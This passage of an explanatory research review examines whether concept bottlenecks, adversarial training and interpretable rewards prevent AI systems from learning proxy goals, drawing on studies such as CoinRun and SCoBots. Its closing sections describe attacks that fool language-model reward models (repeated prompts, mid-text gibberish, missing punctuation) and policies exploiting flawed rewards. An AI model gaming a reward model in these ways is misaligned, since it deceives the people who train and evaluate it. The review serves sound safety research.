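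The hybrid was 25.7 points more accurate and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also responded better to corrections, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with every concept corrected. Without the new loss, large hybrids had hardly responded to corrections.

The paper also compared the inputs that each model's f weighted most. On average across species, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five inputs with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the strict model. The paper concludes that the hybrid uses its concepts much as a strict model does, and questions whether only the strict one should be called interpretable.

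These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. But we can learn little about the other 517 inputs from the five largest weights. Many weak signals can together outweigh a few strong ones, as with the 10,000 noisy pixels. If each of the 500 unlabelled values had a tenth of a concept's weight and all of them pushed the prediction in the same direction, together they would count for as much as 50 concepts. The two models predict concepts about equally well, so the additional accuracy must come from the unlabelled values.

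The paper also argues that a strict model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its predictions either. Such a model's concepts don't fully determine the correct species, but they do determine the model's answer, so a person who sees the concept values can trace a mistake to them. In the hybrid, the mistake may come from any of 500 unnamed values.

### When the images change

The bird test used photographs from the same collection for training and testing. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also wrote the defence of leakage, had already found with Dominici and other colleagues that leaky models can fail on images unlike those in training, even after people correct the concepts (*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025).

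A plain bottleneck recovers from such a change as people correct its concepts. Each correction replaces a score with a fixed value that f was trained on, so once every concept is correct, f gives the same answer for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In a concept embedding model, a correction instead selects a vector that the model computed from the image, which noise in the photograph has already distorted. Even with every concept corrected, f can still receive an input unlike anything in its training data, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

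In one test, random pixels were turned black or white. With a quarter of the bird concepts available, a concept embedding model's accuracy fell from 74.4% on clean photographs to 24.1% when 5% of the pixels were corrupted. Correcting all the concepts did not raise its accuracy on noisy photographs to the level it reached on clean ones.

The proposed solution, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, the same for every image, and adds a residual computed from the image. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.99, 92% of the residual remains, and at p = 0.5 none does. Noise tends to make the concept predictions less certain, so less of the residual remains. During training, MixCEM randomly drops residuals so that it learns to predict the label from the fixed vectors alone.

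Without corrections, MixCEM was only a little better on the noisy birds, at 29.7%. After corrections, it beat concept embedding models by up to about 48 points on noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts. As a minimum standard, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also proposed that after people correct some concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only those concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces. The other models designed for incomplete concept lists usually did not.

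They also trained models on birds whose backgrounds indicated the species, then tested them on birds whose backgrounds did not. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept on it was corrected, MixCEM was over ten points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained to respond to corrections. It still was not always as accurate as it had been on familiar images.

MixCEM shuts out the residual when the model is uncertain about a concept, regardless of whether a person could understand what the residual contains. If a clear photograph contains a faint, misleading pattern, the model may still predict every concept confidently and let the pattern through almost unchanged.

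### What a residual channel lets back in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls it a legitimate concern that leakage can make shortcuts easier for a model to learn. The paper does not try to rebut this concern, arguing that all neural networks learn shortcuts and that other research deals with the problem.

Although shortcuts are a general problem, excluding them is one of the main reasons to use a bottleneck. If a concept model can use grass to recognise cows through its residual, as an ordinary network can, the list of concepts has not restricted it. The sufficiency condition makes this worse because it requires the residual to carry every unlisted feature that predicts the answer, and doing so lowers the loss. A spot behind the eye and an invisible camera artefact are treated the same if they are equally predictive. In the coin game, a residual could carry C.

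Residual channels therefore restore accuracy by letting back in the features that the bottleneck was meant to exclude. This can be worthwhile for a radiologist who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, as long as new x-rays resemble the training x-rays. But it defeats the purpose for a designer who wants to know that a model cannot rely on features nobody has named.

A side channel that can be switched off, like the one Havasi and colleagues built, offers a partial compromise. Developers can run the model with the channel on and off and examine the inputs on which the answers differ, since unnamed features must have changed those answers. A very incomplete list of concepts would leave many such inputs to examine. If the two settings differed in accuracy as much as the hybrid and the strict bottleneck do, they would disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs.

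## Does removing illegible features settle which goal is learned?

In the coin game, removing the invisible pattern C reduced the number of objectives that fit the training data from 64 to 4, but reaching the wall was still one of them. The experiment the game is based on shows that real agents learn goals of this kind, which anyone can see and name.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent trained on 100,000 levels generated by an algorithm, so it had to learn to play instead of memorising routes. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

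The researchers then placed the coin in random locations. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still playing competently. As in Shah and colleagues' sphere task, the reward had been correct throughout training.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents missed it far less often in the test levels. Higher percentages reduced the misses further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even agents that had never trained with a relocated coin missed it slightly less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

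### Goals that pass both filters

The agent could have been aiming for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

Training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each screen. The critic gave high values to screens near the end of a level whether or not they showed a coin, and the highest values to those where the agent was just in front of the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, "right" and "wall".

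Adversarial training would probably not rule out any of these goals, because the coin and the wall are plainly visible and a small change to the pixels does not swap left and right. A concept bottleneck would not rule them out either if its list of concepts included "coin touched", "wall reached" and "distance travelled to the right".

If the designers left position out of the list of concepts, they would remove the skill along with the proxy, because an agent has to know where things are to reach a coin. Restricting only the model that computes the reward would not have solved the problem in CoinRun, where the reward already depended only on the coin and the agent still learned to go right.

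As in the coin game, legibility made the ambiguity easier to fix with new levels, though the fix can take more data than it did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

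They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents tended to go by shape more than colour, so we can't assume agents will always resolve this ambiguity the same way.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a visible proxy

Adversarial training can even make a model rely more on a proxy that people can see. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures and five sizes each of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbation limits.

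In one test, the researchers placed objects on new backgrounds, taken either from other pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background measures how much a network relies on the background. In the second test, Waterbirds, networks classify birds as land birds or water birds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures. The researchers retrained only each network's last layer on these pictures, then compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The table shows how many of the robust networks had a larger gap than an ordinary network with the same architecture.

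| Test | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps generally grew as the limit increased. One network trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were random instead of matching, while the ordinary network lost 9.7%.

The robust networks' lower accuracy on clean images doesn't explain this. Robust and ordinary networks kept about the same share of their clean accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs, but robust networks kept a smaller share on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, where the usual backgrounds no longer helped.

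### Why the size of a proxy matters

Moayeri and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only accompany it. They proved that the average loss under attack is

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the average squared error on unaltered data, ε is the attack limit, and c₁ and c₂ are constants (about 0.80 and 0.36). The term ‖θ‖ measures how far an attacker can move the prediction for each unit of ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of their absolute values.

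For example, suppose the answer equals a core feature, and a spurious feature is always either equal to the core feature or three times as large. Each row of the table gives weights that predict the training data perfectly.

| Spurious feature | Core weight | Spurious weight | ‖θ‖ under ℓ2 | ‖θ‖ under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either size | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same size | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
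| Three times as large | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Three times as large | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under an ℓ2 limit, using both features protects the model even if they are the same size, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so using both gives no protection unless the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one. In that case, relying on the spurious feature alone is safest. Real spurious features are less reliable than this one, but if the attack is strong enough, the model will still rely on them despite some extra error.

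For photographs, Moayeri and colleagues interpret scale as the size of the change needed to make a feature point to the wrong class. Backgrounds often have a large scale in this sense because they fill much of the picture. This fits the earlier Gaussian example, in which robust training favoured whichever features were large under the attacker's distance measure.

A proxy can make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with their class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class in training, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the same correlation. High accuracy under attack is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the intended feature.

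### Exceptions at small attack limits

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found cases where perturbing the training data reduces reliance on a spurious feature. They studied linear classifiers with one core feature and one spurious feature, which usually agreed in the training data but agreed only half the time in the test data.

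Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved test accuracy when the spurious correlation in training was moderate. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious feature did. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

We can see why from their formulas in the extreme case, where the two features always agree in training. If both features have a variance of 1, the best classifier weights each by its average signal. An ℓ∞ attacker subtracts ε from both signals, which hurts the weaker one more:

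- If the core signal is 2 and the spurious signal is 1, an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the spurious weight from a half of the core weight to a third.
- If the signals are the other way round, the same attack raises the spurious weight from twice the core weight to three times.

An ℓ2 attacker reduces both signals in proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

These experiments used synthetic data with only two features, so we can't infer from them how common such exceptions are in real images. But they fit the mixed results that Moayeri and colleagues got with ℓ∞ networks. CoinRun resembles the extreme case, since the coin and the wall always appeared together in training. The wall takes up more of the screen than the coin, so adversarial training could plausibly make an agent rely on the wall even more, though neither study tested this on an agent.

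### A bottleneck that relied less on backgrounds

Concept bottlenecks did better when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of bird photographs. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new scene, with a different kind of place for each species. In training, every black-billed cuckoo might be on a forest path. They then reassigned the places for testing, so the cuckoos might all be in coffee shops.

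The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the three kinds of bottleneck misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training. This makes the network that predicts the concept less likely to rely on the background.

This is evidence that a bottleneck can reduce a model's reliance on a visible proxy, but the bottlenecks still misclassified about half of the birds. They also got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice the rate on the original photographs. The background may have influenced the concept values, although pasted birds may also be harder to recognise. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

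The benefit depends on training on each concept in varied settings, as with Furby and colleagues' playing cards. CoinRun lacked this variety, since "coin touched" was true only next to the wall.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can give a concept the wrong meaning and still get every answer right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in neuro-symbolic predictors. These resemble concept bottlenecks, but people write f as logical rules, and the training data normally includes the right answers but no concept labels.

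In their example, a car must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. If the car's network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still always stop when it should. But if developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues count the possible meanings in much the same way as we counted objectives in the coin game. Let α be the function that turns the true concepts c into the ones the network reports. It fits the training data if

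f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data.

Suppose there are three switches, and the answer is whether an odd number of them are on. Four of the eight combinations give each answer. α can replace each combination with any of the four that give the same answer, so even with every possible case in the training data, 4^8 = 65,536 functions fit, and only one reports all the switches correctly.

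The architecture can remove this ambiguity. If the model has to read every switch with the same function, only four functions are possible: copy it, flip it, always report "on" or always report "off". Only copying gives the right answer every time. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 models of each of three designs on this task. Every model learned a shortcut, but none did when the models had to process the concepts separately.

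But separate processing was not enough when the training data left out many combinations. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the models trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One design scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums but only 0.2 for identifying the digits. These are F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model scored 71.4 for choosing actions and 39.4 for recognising the concepts. Also training it on concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

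*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the only rule is that two digits must add up to 3, a network can swap 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 without breaking the rule. The three features in the coin game had the same kind of symmetry.

Extra information can break a symmetry. When Marconato and colleagues trained models to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, the models' concept scores rose above 98. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that a new design raised the concept score on a similar digit task from 4% to 96% with one labelled example of each concept. A little data can therefore be enough, as in CoinRun, if developers know which concepts to label.

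### Correct concepts, ambiguous rule

An ordinary concept bottleneck also has to learn f, which is another source of ambiguity. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd. For a version with small digits, they counted 64 shortcuts when people supplied the rule and about 100,000 when the model had to learn it.

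They then left out of the training data all pairs in which only the second digit was odd. One rule that fits the remaining examples is to subtract the second digit's parity from the first's, counting odd as 1 and even as 0. This gives 1 for odd sums and 0 for even ones in training, but −1 for the missing pairs. The table shows a concept bottleneck's F1 scores, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Extra training | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
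|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers for true concept values | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with concept labels for every training example, the model usually failed on the missing pairs. Labels can train g to read digits, but they do not determine which function of the digits f computes. As Bortolotti and colleagues point out, if two concepts are strongly correlated, as "coin touched" and "wall reached" were, f can use either one.

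### Means that become ends

In the examples so far, the proxy happened to accompany the target. A proxy can also be a step towards the target, which makes it harder to separate from what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

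The same ambiguity can affect a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score an agent's behaviour. People often compare two short clips and say which is better. A common training method assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip, but they may also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people do this, in a simplified case with unlimited data, the learned reward for each situation equals a constant plus the situation's value, which is the future reward that people expect from it.

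They use a small example to show how much harm this can do. An agent moves between three states:

- In the common state, it earns nothing. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability.
- In the intermediate state, it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal.
- In the goal state, it earns a large reward and then returns to the common state.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for the intermediate state, because people know that state leads to the goal.

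| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Move on to the goal | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 5.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will never leave the intermediate state, which is the worst possible outcome. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this mistake so harmful. The agent cannot reach the truly rewarding states often, and it can easily stay in or return to states that lead to them but are themselves unrewarding. Their proof of severe misalignment covers only this three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends in a less clear-cut way.

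Something similar happened in an earlier experiment they describe. An agent trained on a learned reward played Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which it had to use a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because it earned reward for being close to success.

Agents can also confuse means with ends when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in a maze where each chest required a key and there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

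People can easily see and name keys, ladders and vegetables, so neither filter would remove them. Designers could leave them off a list of concepts for the reward, but only after deciding which concepts are ends and which are means.

### Do fragile features reveal anything about goals?

These cases might suggest that illegible features have little to do with which goal is learned. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, separates goal misgeneralization from a loss of competence. In the comments on the post, readers disagreed about whether a classifier that mislabels a panda has merely lost competence. One argued that if the failure is more than that, the training objective is at fault, because fragile features help minimise the average error on ordinary images and that objective doesn't require a model to withstand attacks.

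This objection is largely right about classifiers. A classifier doesn't pursue goals, so a wrong label can't show that it has the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues agree that failures of capability and of goals are hard to separate in supervised learning. For agents, they proposed comparing whether a path is better explained by the agent pursuing some objective or by it only reacting to what is in front of it.

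The method was tested on simulated paths through a grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing an objective when the agent went straight to the goal's old position, but only 7% when the agent started in an unfamiliar place and wandered at random. The method requires a list of possible objectives, which is hard to write for a complex environment and could easily leave out a feature nobody has noticed.

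The objection is less convincing when an agent uses a fragile feature to recognise its target. Suppose an agent in the coin game detects coins by looking for C, and C appears on a rock. The agent will competently do the wrong thing, avoiding every obstacle on its way to the rock. This is true whether we say it is aiming for C or aiming for coins and mistaking the rock for one.

A comment on the LessWrong post *ironing out the squiggles* comes closer to this view. It argues that adversarial examples suggest models don't learn what we want by default, and that adversarial training treats only the symptoms by making models rely less on certain features. The background tests support the second point, since many networks that had become harder to fool with small changes relied more on backgrounds.

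It is still unclear how often agents learn goals based on features that people can't see. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the suspected proxies all had simple names, such as "right", "yellow" and "keys". But the researchers chose these experiments to separate features they had already thought of. Experiments chosen this way can show that visible proxies are a problem, but they are poorly suited to finding proxies that people can't see. The researchers also acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour.

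## Have these restrictions been tried on agents and reward models?

Most of the evidence on concept bottlenecks and adversarial training comes from image classifiers. Fewer studies have applied them to game-playing agents or to reward models, whose scores are used to train another model. Some of these changed the conditions after training to see what the system had learned, as Langosco and colleagues did with CoinRun, while others measured only accuracy or readability.

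### An agent that chooses from objects and relations

A list of attributes such as "wing colour" is not enough to play a video game, because a player also has to know where things are relative to each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore put several bottlenecks in a row. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose each action in three steps:

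1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A relation extractor applies functions that people have written, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses an action from the resulting values.

The action selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, which people can read as a series of tests. In a skiing game, for example, one agent moved right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. People can guide the agent by deleting objects, properties or relations, or by adding a reward based on them.

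The table compares SCoBots with ordinary deep agents, which learn from the screen. It shows average scores on five of the nine Atari games in the study.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
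| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |

The bottlenecks lowered scores little or not at all in these games, although the deep agents were weak baselines in some of them. On an older version of Kangaroo, for example, a deep agent with the same amount of training scored 13,297. Human guidance can make the agents worse, as it did in Boxing when people deleted concepts they considered unimportant.

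### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The decision tree of an unguided SCoBot showed that it chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be easier to track.

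The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. The deep agents' ordinary results had not revealed this weakness. Maps of the pixels that influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for playing.

To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These played ordinary Pong as well as before (scoring 17.5 compared with 17.2) and could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result is unsurprising, because hiding the opponent doesn't change the input of an agent that never receives the opponent's position. It confirms that the agent no longer uses the opponent's paddle, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

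The opponent's paddle is a visible proxy, like the wall in the coin game, and the bottleneck did not automatically exclude it because it was on the original list of concepts. The bottleneck made the agent's rule readable, so people could notice the proxy and remove it. Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as goal misalignment, but it is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because agents that play at random level are no longer competent. They may have been trying to return the ball but lost their only way to locate it.

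The study also provides little evidence about features that people cannot see. The object extractor read the game's memory instead of the screen, so its values were almost exact and left little room for leakage. In a separate test, the researchers made it miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions. Agents with a neural action selector still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, random errors are less of a threat than a learned extractor whose values consistently depend on a hidden pattern.

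### Readable concepts do not repair a reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots scored fairly well without completing the level. Guided SCoBots completed it after the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey. The fault was in the reward, and restricting the agent's features would not have corrected it.

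A reward built from readable concepts can fail too. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent according to its horizontal distance from the next two flags so that it would ski between them, but it learned to stop there. They then added a reward for speed, and the guided agents' average score rose to −6,530, while the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots both averaged −23,004.

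### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most variations made the game easier. In one variation of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored lower on the variations overall. SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20%.

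This was a test under new conditions, and it suggests that restricting agents to objects and relations helps but does not remove every shortcut. One cannot tell from the scores alone which shortcut an agent used, or whether it had learned the wrong goal or merely lost its skill. A readable policy can help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent's policy was a decision tree, so the problem could be seen before any test. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. A later tree solved the randomised levels and was still readable.

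Small changes to pixels cannot move a coin away from a wall, but an adversary can also choose whole levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the adversary looks for levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. In the coin game, an agent that runs to the wall would have high regret whenever the coin was elsewhere, so the adversary would choose such levels for training.

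The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. If levels that separate the coin from the wall are rare, an agent can ignore them and still do well on average. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on random levels, although it did not always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. This method can rule out visible proxies only if the level generator can produce levels that separate them from the target.

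### A reward model with ten named concepts

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons. Given a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the model assigns scores r, and training assumes that people prefer y with probability

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An ordinary reward model computes r from any feature of the text. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, instead compute it from ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is

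r(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y),

where c₁ to c₁₀ are the response's concept scores and w₁ to w₁₀ are weights that depend on the prompt. Suppose that for a medical question, correctness has a weight of 2 and readability a weight of 0.5. If one response scores 1 point higher on correctness, 2 points lower on readability and the same on everything else, its reward is 2 − 1 = 1 point higher. The model then gives it a 73% chance of being preferred.

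The training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses by 17 language models. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues looked for the labels that would teach the model most. Their best method chose labels by expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction).

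H is uncertainty in bits, and the averages are over versions of the model that are plausible given the data so far. If one version gives a 90% chance that the first response is more truthful and another gives 10%, the average prediction is 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each version's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, and a label would help to settle which version is right. If both versions give 50%, the average prediction is just as uncertain, but the gain is zero because the versions make the same prediction and a label could not help to settle which is right.

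Over five training runs, this method improved the accuracy of the concept predictions faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the concepts with the most variable predictions did not help much. Accuracy at predicting which response was preferred stayed about the same for every method. Since the main experiment compared ways of choosing labels, it doesn't show how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy.

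Laguna and colleagues tested only accuracy and readability. They did not train a language model on the reward, so nobody knows whether it would have pursued the ten concepts or exploited errors in their scores. The design also allows both hidden and visible proxies. The concept scores are soft and the reward model learns them jointly with the preferences, both of which favour leakage. "Helpfulness" is so broad that its score could reflect almost anything GPT-4o tends to favour, including a confident tone.

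### Readable rewards that taught the wrong goal

An earlier study did train agents on a readable reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, represented the reward as a decision tree. Each test compares one quantity with a threshold, such as "is the distance to the goal at least 1.16?", and each end point of the tree has a fixed reward. The method learns the tree from comparisons between recorded runs:

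1. People say which of two runs is better, and the algorithm estimates a score for each run that fits their answers.
2. It divides each run's score equally among the run's time steps.
3. It splits the possible situations into groups, choosing the thresholds that best explain the scores, and rewards each group according to its average share.
4. It removes splits that do not improve the predictions enough to justify a larger tree.

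Each of the four test tasks used about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the task's original reward, agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as ordinary agents in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the method still worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed in a maze and a driving task.

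In the driving task, the car started each run facing right, and the goal could be anywhere. Goals to the right were easier to reach, so most of the successful recordings showed the car driving straight ahead. The learned tree gave its highest reward for being near the goal, as intended. But it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line and, in some situations, rewarded facing away from the goal. The trained agent sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it.

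Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward favours behaviour that accompanied success as well as behaviour that caused it. Dividing the score equally among time steps encourages this, because everything that happens in a good run gets some of the credit. In the maze, most runs that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the tree rewarded the entire upper third and the agent had no incentive to continue to the food. However, the same recordings had produced good rewards when a program made the comparisons, so the unbalanced data cannot fully explain the failure.

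Every quantity in these trees was easy to understand. Some trees still rewarded the wrong goals, but the researchers could find the faulty branches by reading them. They also reduced such errors by collecting comparisons while the agent was learning. In one run, the spacecraft learned to crash because the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed. In a second run, a person gave the same number of comparisons, spread over a longer part of the training. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer. As the agent's behaviour changed, it produced examples that distinguished landing safely from being near the ground.

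Bewley and Lecue checked the trained agents against the original reward, which is a stronger test than measuring accuracy. But they tested the agents on the tasks they had trained on, not on versions designed to separate the goal from its proxies.

### What is a small change to a text?

Adversarial training on images assumes that small pixel changes leave the correct label the same, and its attacks search in many small steps. Attacks on text can't take such small steps, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no text lies halfway between "safe" and "unsafe". The number of changes is also a poor guide to whether the correct judgement has changed. Changing one letter, from "now" to "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite may leave an answer just as good as before.

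Researchers can avoid the first difficulty by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. PGD works on these numbers much as it does on pixels, with an ℓ2 limit on the size of the change. But the altered numbers usually do not correspond to any token, so no real text would produce them. Attacks can instead produce real text, but then researchers need some other reason to believe that the text deserves a low score.

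### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this purpose. They trained a language model to write responses that the target model R₁ scores highly and the second model R₂ scores very low. For a response y to prompt x, the attacker's reward is

- R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above the average score of ordinary responses to that prompt
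- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The number λ is greater than 1 to favor responses that R₂ scores very low, and C is chosen so that the reward is always lower in the second case than in the first.

The attack exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they examined. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded in at most 20% of cases. Anyone can see these flaws in the responses, so the models' scores evidently didn't account for things that matter to people.

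Bukharin and colleagues tried to make a reward model more robust by adding about 1,000 adversarial responses to its training data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt, and retraining the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

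They also trained language models on the new rewards. A language model trained for too long on a flawed reward often starts to exploit it, and its answers get worse while its scores keep rising. With the adversarially trained reward, the models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before the answers got worse.

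This attack can only find responses on which the two reward models disagree, much as Nakkiran's modified attack exploited flaws specific to one network. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss bad responses that both models rate highly. The method therefore seems better suited to fixing flaws in one reward model than to removing a proxy that many reward models share.

### Typos, swapped words and inserted sentences

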